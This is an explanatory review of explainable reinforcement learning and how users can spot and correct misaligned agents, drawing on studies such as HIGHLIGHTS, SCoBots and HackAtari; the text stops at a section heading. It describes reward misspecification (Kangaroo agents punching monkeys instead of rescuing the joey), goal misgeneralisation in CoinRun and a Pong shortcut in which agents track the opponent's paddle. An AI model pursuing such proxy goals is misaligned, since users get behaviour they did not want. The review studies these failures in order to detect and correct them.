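# Explanations that help users detect and correct misaligned reinforcement learning agents

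## What the agent learns, what the user sees and what an explanation adds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a warehouse or a road, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers have applied the method to games and robots, and the people who work alongside the resulting agents often know little about AI. An agent's behaviour is misaligned if it completes its task but acts in a way these people do not want.

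Explainable reinforcement learning is research on making agents understandable to humans. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field's recent growth to a project on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Much of the field's work stops once the user has an explanation. It is harder to test whether the user can then recognise unwanted behaviour and change it.

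### What the agent learns

The agent's problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance where a robot is and what it is holding. An action is one of the things the agent can do in that state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function gives the number the agent receives for each step. This number is the task reward, which training maximises. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent starts without the transition and reward functions and has to learn by acting. It learns a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network.

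The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and a robot receives no reward for two steps and then 10 on the third, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

The value function Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With good estimates of Q, choosing is easy: take the action with the highest value. A common algorithm, Q-learning, builds the estimates from experience. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update rule as

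$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 0, the best value available in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new estimate is 5 + 0.5 × (0 + 9 − 5) = 7. The 7 replaces the 5, and the agent keeps no note of what went into it.

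That becomes a problem when somebody asks why the agent chose an action. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that receives a negative reward for being close to stairs and so learns to prefer another route. To illustrate with invented numbers and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose that going up takes the robot to a goal worth 10 in three steps but loses 1 on the first step for passing the stairs, so Q(up) = −1 + 0 + 8.1 = 7.1. Going down and around a wall takes four steps with no penalty, so Q(down) = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and the robot goes down. But Q(up) would also be roughly 7.1 if there were no stairs and the goal on that side were worth 8.77. The robot can choose an action from these values alone, but a user can't tell from them whether the stairs affected the choice.

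A user who asks why the robot took the long way can be told, correctly, that 7.29 is more than 7.1 and still not know the reason. In one experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues gave a group of participants explanations like this, for example that the average Q was 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. They propose recovering the missing reasons with influence predictors, extra models that estimate how strongly each source of reward bears on a state and action. Some agents learn the policy as a separate network instead of deriving it from Q, but a network that outputs only action probabilities reveals no more about the stairs.

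### What the user sees, and what the user can do

A person watching the robot sees where it goes and what it does, but not the rewards or the values of the routes it did not take. The person may also see more than the agent does. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen game for their experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. The game world is a grid of 15 by 15 squares, and the agent observes only a small window around itself. Someone who can see the whole room could easily conclude that the agent ignored an object that was never in its window.

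People also differ in what they can do about unwanted behaviour. A developer can correct the algorithm, change the reward or retrain the agent, but an end user usually can do none of these. Singh and colleagues argue that end users can still steer an agent, because its policy is a learned response to its surroundings, which the user can change. In their example, a robot behaves unexpectedly because of the colour of a pallet, which the user had not thought important. Once the cause is known, a developer might retrain the robot to ignore colour, and the user can swap the pallet. Some systems also accept feedback from the user, and some let the user ask questions.

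An explanation is actionable if somebody can do something with it, but researchers disagree about what counts. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) define actionability as the ability of explanations to affect human behaviour, and they want researchers to assess it by measuring that behaviour. Mansi and Riedl (2023) use a broader definition in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* They count changes in what the user understands or believes, interactions with the explanation interface (such as asking for more information), and actions outside the system, such as asking another person for help or no longer using the system.

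*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) provides some evidence for the wider view. The study interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems that recommend drug doses or course placements. It counted 2,190 changes in mental state in response to explanations, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 interactions with the system. The participants were describing what they would do with a mock-up that did not respond to them, which probably raised the count of mental changes relative to actions, and the systems were not reinforcement learning agents. Still, an explanation can be useful when its first effect is on a belief. To help someone correct an agent, that belief has to point to a change the person can make. The developer of the stairs robot can use the size of the penalty, while the person who lives with the robot can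 use the fact that the stairs matter, because she can block them off.

### Mental models and how to measure them

The user's mental model of the agent consists of their beliefs about what it seeks, what it perceives and what it will do next. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines the term more broadly as a user's understanding of the AI system. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps the user interpret, predict and mentally simulate the system, and know its limits.

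Researchers can't observe a user's mental model directly, so they set tasks that a user with a good model should be able to do. The most common task is predicting the agent's next action. Alabdulkarim and colleagues, for instance, asked participants whether the agent would go up or down. This task is easy to score but, with only two options, also easy to guess. Gyevnar and Towers add that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a user who can predict the next one may understand little of the larger plan.

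Another task is to name the cause of an error. In Singh and colleagues' study, participants watched an agent fail to make coffee, then chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases to describe what had gone wrong in its surroundings. Only one of the 16 combinations was right, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. A user who answers correctly is also close to knowing what to do, because they have named the thing to put back.

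A third approach is to ask people to choose the better agent. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a version by Septon and colleagues, who trained agents on reward functions ranging from optimal human behaviour to irrational behaviour and asked users which of two randomly drawn agents was better. This is probably the most relevant of the tasks for detecting misaligned behaviour, because a user can predict an agent's every move without noticing that a better agent was available.

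Doing well on one task does not guarantee doing well on another. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which operators controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method to assess understanding.

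Ratings of satisfaction and trust record users' attitudes. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. Milani and colleagues warn that people may believe an explanation is useful when it is not. They found user studies of any kind in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed. Towers and colleagues report that the figure was 16 of 74 in a later edition of the survey.

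An experiment by Towers and colleagues with 100 people showed that how well users feel they understand an agent can differ greatly from how well they actually do. The researchers trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants had to work out from an explanation which goal an agent was pursuing, and a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

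| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Description of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence giving the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the one-sentence description about as well as the video, but with the description they were right barely more often than chance. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right 20.8% of the time. Several participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them, which might explain their wrong answers but not their confidence. Because of this confusion, and because each person answered only four questions per explanation, the exact ranking of the methods is somewhat uncertain.

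*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified. If the agent is misaligned, a good explanation should lower the user's trust, so a study that counts higher trust as success would rate that explanation a failure.

### What an explanation can be about

Researchers in this field have not agreed on how to classify explanations. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Milani and colleagues' scheme is more useful for following the reward because it has a separate category for explanations of training and reward.

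Explanations of single decisions, which Milani and colleagues call feature importance, identify what in the current state affected the agent's choice. For example, software can make a saliency map by blurring parts of the image that the agent receives, measuring how much the policy's output changes, and highlighting the regions where it changes most. Another method uses a small decision tree that imitates the neural network, although the user then reads an explanation of the tree rather than the network. Milani and colleagues are sceptical of some of these methods because the conclusions people draw from saliency maps are highly subjective, and a fluent sentence modelled on how a human would justify the action can be plausible without being faithful to what drives the agent's choices.

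Explanations of the learning process and the decision problem deal with training experience, the agent's model of its environment, or the reward. Reward decomposition is the clearest example. The designer splits the reward into named parts before training, and the agent learns a separate Q for each. For the stairs robot, "up" would then score 8.1 for the goal and −1 for the stairs, while "down" would score 7.29 for the goal and nothing for the stairs. The robot would have gone up if only the goal counted, but the −1 for the stairs made it choose down. Because the parts have to be chosen before training, this method cannot be used on an agent that is already trained. Other methods in the group trace a decision to influential training experiences, but Milani and colleagues note of one such method that it remains unclear how to amend the training to remove an undesirable behaviour.

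Policy-level explanations describe an agent's long-term behaviour through representative episodes or a graph of the stages it passes through. They suit a user who wants to know how the agent generally behaves. Because they are summaries, they may omit an odd habit that appears in only a few states.

### From watching to checking

An explanation is one step in a loop: the user observes the agent, judges its behaviour, asks about it, understands the answer, corrects the agent and checks the result. Suppose the person who lives with the stairs robot notices that it always takes the long way round when it carries her tea. She compares this with what she wants, which she has probably never written down, and decides that she would prefer a shorter route so that the tea arrives hot.

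Hoffman and colleagues list the questions that typically lead people to seek an explanation, including why the system did not do something else, what it will do next, and what it would have done if something had been different. People seem to value being able to ask their own questions, though the evidence is limited. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), six of the eight participants who could query an agent's behaviour adjusted their confidence in a justifiable way, while all five who received a fixed selection of videos mentioned a lack of control. The groups were small and uneven, since four of those five found the right trigger for the agent's behaviour when asked to form a hypothesis from two videos, compared with two of the eight.

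If the answer mentions the stairs, her mental model changes, and she should now be able to predict that the robot will also avoid the staircase at the other end of the house. She may decide that the detour is sensible and that her expectation was wrong. Otherwise, she can block off the stairs or, if the robot accepts feedback, tell it that she prefers the short route. A developer could lower the penalty and retrain the robot.

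Last, she checks whether blocking the stairs worked by asking for another cup of tea. If the robot still goes the long way round, the stairs may not have been the reason, or the policy may have no useful response to a barrier that was absent from its training. This test is quicker than sending feedback to a company, which is hard to check when nothing visibly changes for months. The participants whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what would happen after they reported an error, and one teacher expected to lose faith in a system that took a semester to respond.

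## How an agent can be misaligned without failing

The stairs robot delivers the tea whichever way it goes, so counting completed deliveries can't show whether its owner is right to object to the detour. An agent fails if it does not complete its task. Its behaviour is misaligned if an alternative available to it has a higher expected return under the user's reward, which scores behaviour according to what the user wants.

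If R_U is the user's reward, the expected return of a policy π under it is

$$J_U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_U(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

and π is misaligned if the agent could have followed some other policy π′ with J_U(π′) > J_U(π). This is a strict definition. Hardly any agent does the very best thing for its user all the time, so in practice the size of the gap matters more than whether there is one.

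### A short route and a long one

Suppose a robot can bring a parcel from the front door by two routes. The short route earns a task reward of 4 and the long one earns 2. The short route also passes a sleeping child, and the user assigns that a penalty of 5.

| Route | Task reward | Cost to the user | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Long | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot maximises the task reward, so it takes the short route. It delivers the parcel and gets the highest score it can, but the user ends up 3 points worse off than if it had taken the long route.

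The word "expected" in the definition matters if the child is only sometimes there. Suppose she sleeps there on one afternoon in five and the robot can't tell which. The short route is then worth 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 to the user on average, which is more than the long route's 2, so the robot should always take the short route, even though the user will regret it when the child is there. One bad afternoon is therefore weak evidence of a misaligned policy. The long route becomes better only if the child is there more than 40% of the time.

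Whether an agent is misaligned also depends on the alternatives available to it. A robot with a sensor that detects the child could take the long route only when she is asleep, which would be worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 on average. Always taking the short route would be misaligned for that robot, but not for one without the sensor. If someone locks a door on the long route while the child is asleep, the only alternative to passing her is to leave the parcel. Leaving it scores 0 for the user, which is better than −1, so an aligned robot would fail at its task.

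### Where the two rewards part

The parcel robot's task reward omits something the user cares about, and so does the score in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player commands a submarine. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score rewards shooting enemies but not rescuing divers. An agent can therefore score very well and leave the divers in the water.

A reward can also include the right thing but give it too little weight. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey from monkeys. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that punching monkeys yields more reward over time than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Fixing a reward can cause a new problem. When the same researchers wanted an agent to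 ski between pairs of flags, they added a reward for getting closer to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then had to add another reward for speed.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the task reward is fine, because the wrong goal and the right one led to the same behaviour in training. *HackAtari* gives the example of CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and agents learned to run to the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

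*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation formally. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent behaves like a maximiser of some other reward, R′, both in training and in the new environments, but a maximiser of the intended reward, R, would behave that way only in training. Here R is given for reaching the coin and R′ for reaching the end of the level. Nobody could tell which reward the agent was maximising by watching it on the training levels, and an agent that has to infer its reward from human demonstrations faces a similar ambiguity. The behaviour is not misaligned on those levels, since no alternative would get the coin more often, and the flaw does not affect the user until the coin is moved.

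An agent may also just become clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats this as a separate problem because it needs a different remedy. If an agent plans using a model of its environment, a better model should make the agent less clumsy. But if the agent has the wrong goal, a better model could help the agent reach it.

Users may also care how an agent does something, even when they are happy with the result. Suppose the tea robot can approach its owner's chair from the front or from behind in the same number of steps. Both routes earn the same task reward, so which one the robot learns is an accident of training. The owner may hate having a robot come up behind her, while her husband doesn't mind. The same behaviour is then misaligned for her but not for him, and no single reward will suit every household. By contrast, almost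 everybody would agree about the sleeping child, so a designer could fix that problem for all users at once.

People may not think to state such preferences because they assume the agent already shares them. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake. The researchers found that viewers could think the agent's goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of the reward.

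### When the agent is right

Now suppose the designer of a parcel robot did include the child in the reward. One afternoon the robot takes the long route, which annoys the user because she thinks the child is at school. She believes the short route is worth 4 and the long one 2. In fact the child has come home ill and is asleep, so the short route is worth −1 and the long one is still worth 2. Her objection is a false alarm because, although there is nothing wrong with what she wants, she doesn't know the child is home. If she trained the robot to take the short route on afternoons like this one, she would lose 3 points each time.

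She is surprised because the robot did not do what she predicted. Her surprise reveals a gap in her mental model of the robot, but it doesn't show whether the robot could have done something better. In this case the robot is right. She may also see a robot do the wrong thing and not be surprised. If the first robot has taken the short route every day for a month and she doesn't know that the child naps there, she will expect the robot to take it again tomorrow.

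Even when something is wrong, a user's surprise is not enough to identify the problem. If a user sees a robot go past the child's room and did not expect it to, at least four explanations would fit.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The task reward omits the child. | The reward covers only delivery and speed, and the robot goes this way whether or not the child is asleep. |
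| The robot learned to follow the hall light, which in training was on only when the child was awake. | The reward does penalise passing a sleeping child, and the robot goes the long way if someone switches the light off. |
| The user dislikes having a robot near the bedrooms at any time. | She still prefers the long route when nobody is asleep, though others in the house may not. |
| The child is staying with her grandmother. | The user stops objecting when she learns this. |

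Probably only a developer can read the reward, and nobody can see what it does until the light changes. Finding out whether the user is missing a fact takes much less effort, so it makes sense to start there. This also guards against the worst outcome, in which she works to change good behaviour and makes it worse. But the fact has to be true and relevant, since a plausible excuse could just as easily lead her to drop a valid objection.

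### A shortcut in Pong

The hall light example is invented, but agents have learned something very similar in Pong. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The first to 21 points wins, and the final score is the difference in points, so it lies between −21 and 21. Trained agents beat the built-in opponent easily, and nothing in their play looks wrong. Delfosse and colleagues discovered that agents were using the position of the opponent's paddle, rather than the ball's, to decide where to place their own.

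The shortcut works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. They suggest that the opponent may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the image of the ball can flicker.

Saliency maps did not reveal this. For ordinary deep agents, which feed the screen's pixels into a neural network, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were following the ball and trying to hit it past the opponent. The maps did not show how the agent used the highlighted objects.

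The researchers found the shortcut in a different kind of agent, which they had built so that people could read its policy. They call it a SCoBot, short for successive concept bottleneck agent, and it chooses an action in three steps:

1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. A set of functions, which people choose in advance, turns the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
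3. An action selector picks an action from these numbers. The researchers first train the selector as a small neural network and then convert it into a decision tree.

These named properties and relations are the concepts, and they form a bottleneck because the selector receives no other input. At any moment in a game, a person can follow the branches of the tree to see which concepts led to the action. At one moment in Pong, the tree chose its action based on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which suggested that the agent was at least partly ignoring the ball.

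To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of the SCoBot and the deep agents all dropped to the level of random play. This is not quite conclusive for the deep agents, since a neural network might fail simply because it has never seen a screen with a paddle missing. *HackAtari* describes a better test, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. A deep agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. The change had not made the game too hard, since an agent trained on the altered game reached 18.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test with six training algorithms. Five produced agents that went from winning to losing by 13 points or more, but the sixth, IMPALA, only slipped from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

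Because a SCoBot's concepts have names, the researchers could correct the agent by deleting one. They removed the opponent from its list of objects, so the action selector had to learn to play without information about the opponent.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBot | 17.2 | No better than random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |
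| Deep agent | 16.4 | No better than random play |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so someone with only the scores from ordinary Pong could not have known that the first agent had a flaw or that the second one lacked it.

Deleting a concept removes every use the agent makes of it, including good ones such as aiming away from the opponent. The researchers mention that one could instead keep the opponent and remove only the distance between the two paddles. They also found that agents trained with an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either.

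It is debatable whether the Pong agents had the wrong goal. Blüml and colleagues describe the opponent's paddle as something the agent uses to estimate where the ball is. On that view, the agent had the right goal, returning the ball, but used the wrong object to locate it. The CoinRun agents are a clearer case of a wrong goal because they visibly end up somewhere other than the coin. The distinction makes little difference to someone correcting a Pong agent, since the agent has to stop relying on the opponent either way.

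It is less clear how far the method extends beyond simple games. The researchers gave the SCoBots the objects' positions instead of making them find the objects on the screen. They tested nine games, none of which required navigating a maze, as Ms. Pacman does. The researchers also read the tree themselves and saw that something was wrong, but did not test whether an ordinary player would have noticed.

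### What people see when an agent is still learning

The agents in Pong had finished training, but robots that learn from human teachers keep learning while people watch them, and a teacher can easily mistake incomplete learning for a fault. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) looked for such misreadings in answers already collected for *Can You See How I Learn?*, in a second study that followed the interviews about the frozen lake.

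In that study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots. One had to clean up two patches of dirt and leave the room without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Participants first read what each robot was supposed to do and what it was rewarded for. They then watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip they described what they thought the robot's goals were, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned, for a total of 816 answers.

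*Grounding Insight* identifies three patterns in how observers misread a robot's learning. Some took exploration for randomness or concluded that the robot was not learning. Others overlooked gradual improvement or attributed a success to luck ("An accidental movement reached the goal"). Still others thought the robot had the wrong priorities, for instance that it got stuck because it gave too much weight to avoiding furniture. The researchers conclude that people seem to equate visible success with learning.

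The observers were partly right, because exploration is often random. The simulated robot in *Grounding Insight* picks some of its actions at random so that it tries new things. Their mistake was to infer that a robot acting at random learns nothing from what happens. They also estimated what percentage of the task each robot had learned, and as a group they did rather well. Their estimates rose from clip to clip, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and that the other one later overtook it. The paper illustrates the three patterns with quotations but does not count how often each occurred, so it is hard to say how common the misreadings were.

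A failing agent can be learning a great deal because it updates its value estimates long before its behaviour changes. In the Q-learning example above, the old estimate was 5 and the new evidence pointed to 9. The difference of 4 is called the temporal-difference error, written δ. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens propose showing the user a signal based on it, which they call Insight, after the "Aha!" moment in human learning. The signal is the average size of the last N errors, whether they are positive or negative:

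$$\text{Insight}_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert\delta_{t-i}\rvert$$

If the last five errors were 4, 0, −1, 0 and 0, Insight would be (4 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1. The researchers call Insight an affect signal because they hope a robot could express it in a way people understand as readily as they understand each other's feelings.

They tested the signal in a simulation of the cleaning robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Insight had high peaks during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot visibly began to collect more reward. After the behaviour had settled, insight continued in shrinking waves because the estimates were still changing. A teacher who saw the early peaks would have had a reason to be patient with a robot that kept breaking vases, but the experiment involved no human participants.

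Insight also measures only how much the agent's estimates are changing, not whether the agent is learning what the user wants. An agent learning to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong would produce high Insight. Low Insight may be more useful for detecting misaligned behaviour. If the robot is doing something unwanted and Insight has faded, more practice is unlikely to help, and Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a teacher should step in then.

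They also imagine a robot that avoids an empty corner for no apparent reason. Breaking a vase produced the strongest signal in their simulation, so a record of past signals might show a spike in that corner from a collision with an object that someone has since removed. The detour would then be an outdated habit, and the user would be right to object. If the object is still there but out of her sight, her objection is a false alarm. The spike would look the same in both cases, so someone has to check the corner.

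## Choosing which behaviour to show the user

Most users don't know which situations would expose an agent's wrong goal, and the agent's ordinary runs may not include them. If such a situation occurs once in every 200 runs, someone who watches ten runs has about a 5% chance of seeing it. If it never occurs, as when the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level, watching more runs won't reveal the problem.

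Long recordings are also hard to keep watching. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, where viewers may give up before anything important happens. Software can pick out revealing moments from recorded runs when they are rare, but if they never occur, someone has to take the agent to a new place or change its surroundings.

### Picking moments from ordinary runs

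Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a short video summary of an agent's behaviour. It ranks states by their importance, which is the gap between the highest and the lowest action value:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the tea robot is in the hallway, where turning left is worth 7.3 and going straight on is worth 7.1. The gap is only 0.2, so the choice hardly matters. At the top of the stairs, turning back is worth 7 and going forward is worth −20, because the robot would fall. The gap is 27, so the stairs take priority over the hallway in the summary.

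The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of the most important states so far. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it is more important. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so each state is shown with the steps around it. In the experiments, a summary consisted of five 40-step clips chosen from 50 simulated games.

The most important moments may all look alike. Suppose a two-clip summary contains the stairs, with an importance of 25, and the stove, with an importance of 6. The robot then reaches the stairs again, this time with an importance of 27. The basic algorithm drops the stove, leaving two clips of the stairs. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, so it replaces the old stairs clip and keeps the stove.

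Amir and Amir tested both versions with three agents trained on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pacman. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the agents' scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they chose the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were about 3 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and about 5 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

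The opening clips misled participants most in the comparison between the best and worst agents, which should have been the easiest. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent put people off by taking more risks early on. Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

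All three agents had learned from the same reward and differed only in how long they had trained. The experiments therefore show that summaries help people recognise a more capable agent, but not that people would recognise a misaligned one. A misaligned Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle, for example, would look very capable in its highlights.

### When the agent's own values are wrong

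HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the agent's action values, which reflect the task reward. For the parcel robot whose reward omits the sleeping child, the two routes differ in value by 2 whether or not she is asleep, so the algorithm does not favour the afternoons when she is, the only ones the user would object to. The same problem arises with the robot that comes up behind its owner's chair. Approaching from the front has the same value, so the choice between the two adds nothing to the importance of the moment.

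Amir and Amir also note that a poorly trained agent may not recognise the states people find important. In their first experiment, participants significantly preferred the HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for the best-trained agent, possibly because the other agents' value estimates were less accurate. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents. This could help if the agents make different mistakes, but agents trained on the same flawed reward will probably overlook the same states.

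The formula can also exaggerate importance, since one terrible action can create a large gap even if the agent would never take it. For example, a car could swerve into a wall almost anywhere along a road, but not every part of the road is worth showing to the user. Amir and Amir suggest that a user who has to choose between two agents should see the states in which the agents act differently.

### Taking the agent to unfamiliar places

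A summary can include only what happened. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, consider an agent that always starts in the same room and learns to reach a goal. Once trained, it may take almost the same route every time, so no selection of its ordinary runs can show how it would behave in a room it never enters. Their method takes the agent to such places in four steps:

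1. The agent runs as usual in its training environment until the software pauses it at a random moment.
2. A second policy, designed to explore, takes control and moves the agent to a state that it rarely or never visits.
3. The agent's own policy takes over again and finishes the run.
4. The user watches a video of what the agent did from that point on.

The exploring policy moves the agent to a state it can reach. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but could show the user a situation that can't arise. If the user knows where the agent will work, the policy can favour those places. Otherwise it is meant to cover all reachable states evenly. The researchers tested whether unfamiliar states help viewers, using an explorer programmed to pick a reachable square at random and walk to it. They left open how well software could find such states in a more complicated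 world.

The researchers recruited the participants through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk and showed them ten clips of an agent in a grid of four connected rooms. Some saw random clips of ordinary runs. Others saw ordinary runs containing "critical" states, in which the agent strongly favoured one action, and the rest saw clips that began in unfamiliar states. Each participant then answered ten questions of one of two kinds.

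In the first task, participants saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed, and picked its real behaviour from three videos. One wrong video showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In the second, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point.

| Clips shown | Picked the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
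|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary runs | 4% | 63% |
| Ordinary runs with critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from unfamiliar states | 36% | 69% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The method did significantly better than the others on the first task, but its users still did little better than chance, and each group had only ten people. The 4% for people who had watched ordinary runs is more striking, because it is far below chance. They had watched the agent do well in its usual room, and the researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Watching ordinary runs can evidently give users a false belief about the agent.

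On the second task, the groups did not differ significantly. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

The method also depends on the world working in much the same way during use as in training. If a few patches of the user's floor are slippery, a robot may slide somewhere unexpected, and a clip that starts there would still be informative. But if the whole floor is slippery, clips recorded on a dry floor probably won't help.

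### Making the task easier

Someone can also leave the agent where it is and change the task. If the agent then does badly, the new task may simply be harder. Blüml and colleagues tried to rule this out by making Atari games easier. They have created more than 200 variations by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts so that nothing could hurt the mother on her way to her joey. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, they lined the blocks up and stopped them moving. Some changes affect only appearance, such as turning the player's boxer red in Boxing.

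The researchers trained agents only on the original games, then tested them on the changed versions. They also recruited people online, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version for 15 minutes each. The table gives average scores before and after the change for people and for agents trained with DQN, an early method of learning Q with a neural network, and IMPALA, which had held up best in Pong.

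| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite with still, aligned ice | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing with a red player | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pacman with a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the comparison, while even IMPALA's agents lost more than half their performance on 10 of them. People and all the agents did worse on the new Ms. Pacman maze. After subtracting the score expected from random play, people's scores fell by 37% and the DQN agents' scores by 90%.

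The result in Kangaroo is the most useful for detecting a wrong objective. With no monkeys left to punch, an agent that had learned to rescue the joey could have climbed straight up to it, but these agents scored almost nothing. This is good evidence that they had not learned to rescue the joey, but weaker evidence of what they had learned instead, because a neural network can also fail when the screen looks unfamiliar. In Boxing, a change of colour took the agents from winning easily to losing slightly, and it would be odd to conclude from this that they had been pursuing the wrong goal. Blüml and colleagues count both kinds of failure as misalignment, but a user who wants to correct the agent needs to know which kind it is.

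The comparison with people probably overstates the difference. The researchers picked variations that most agents did badly on and that they expected people to do well on. People also played the changed version last, after more practice. The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places, or only about ten people per game. But none of this would explain why an agent's score fell from thousands of points to almost zero when the game became safer.

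The participants played the games themselves, so the study doesn't show whether someone watching an agent would work out what was wrong. A user would also need to think of the right change to the game, whereas the researchers froze the opponent in Pong because they already knew about the shortcut.

### Showing what the agent responds to

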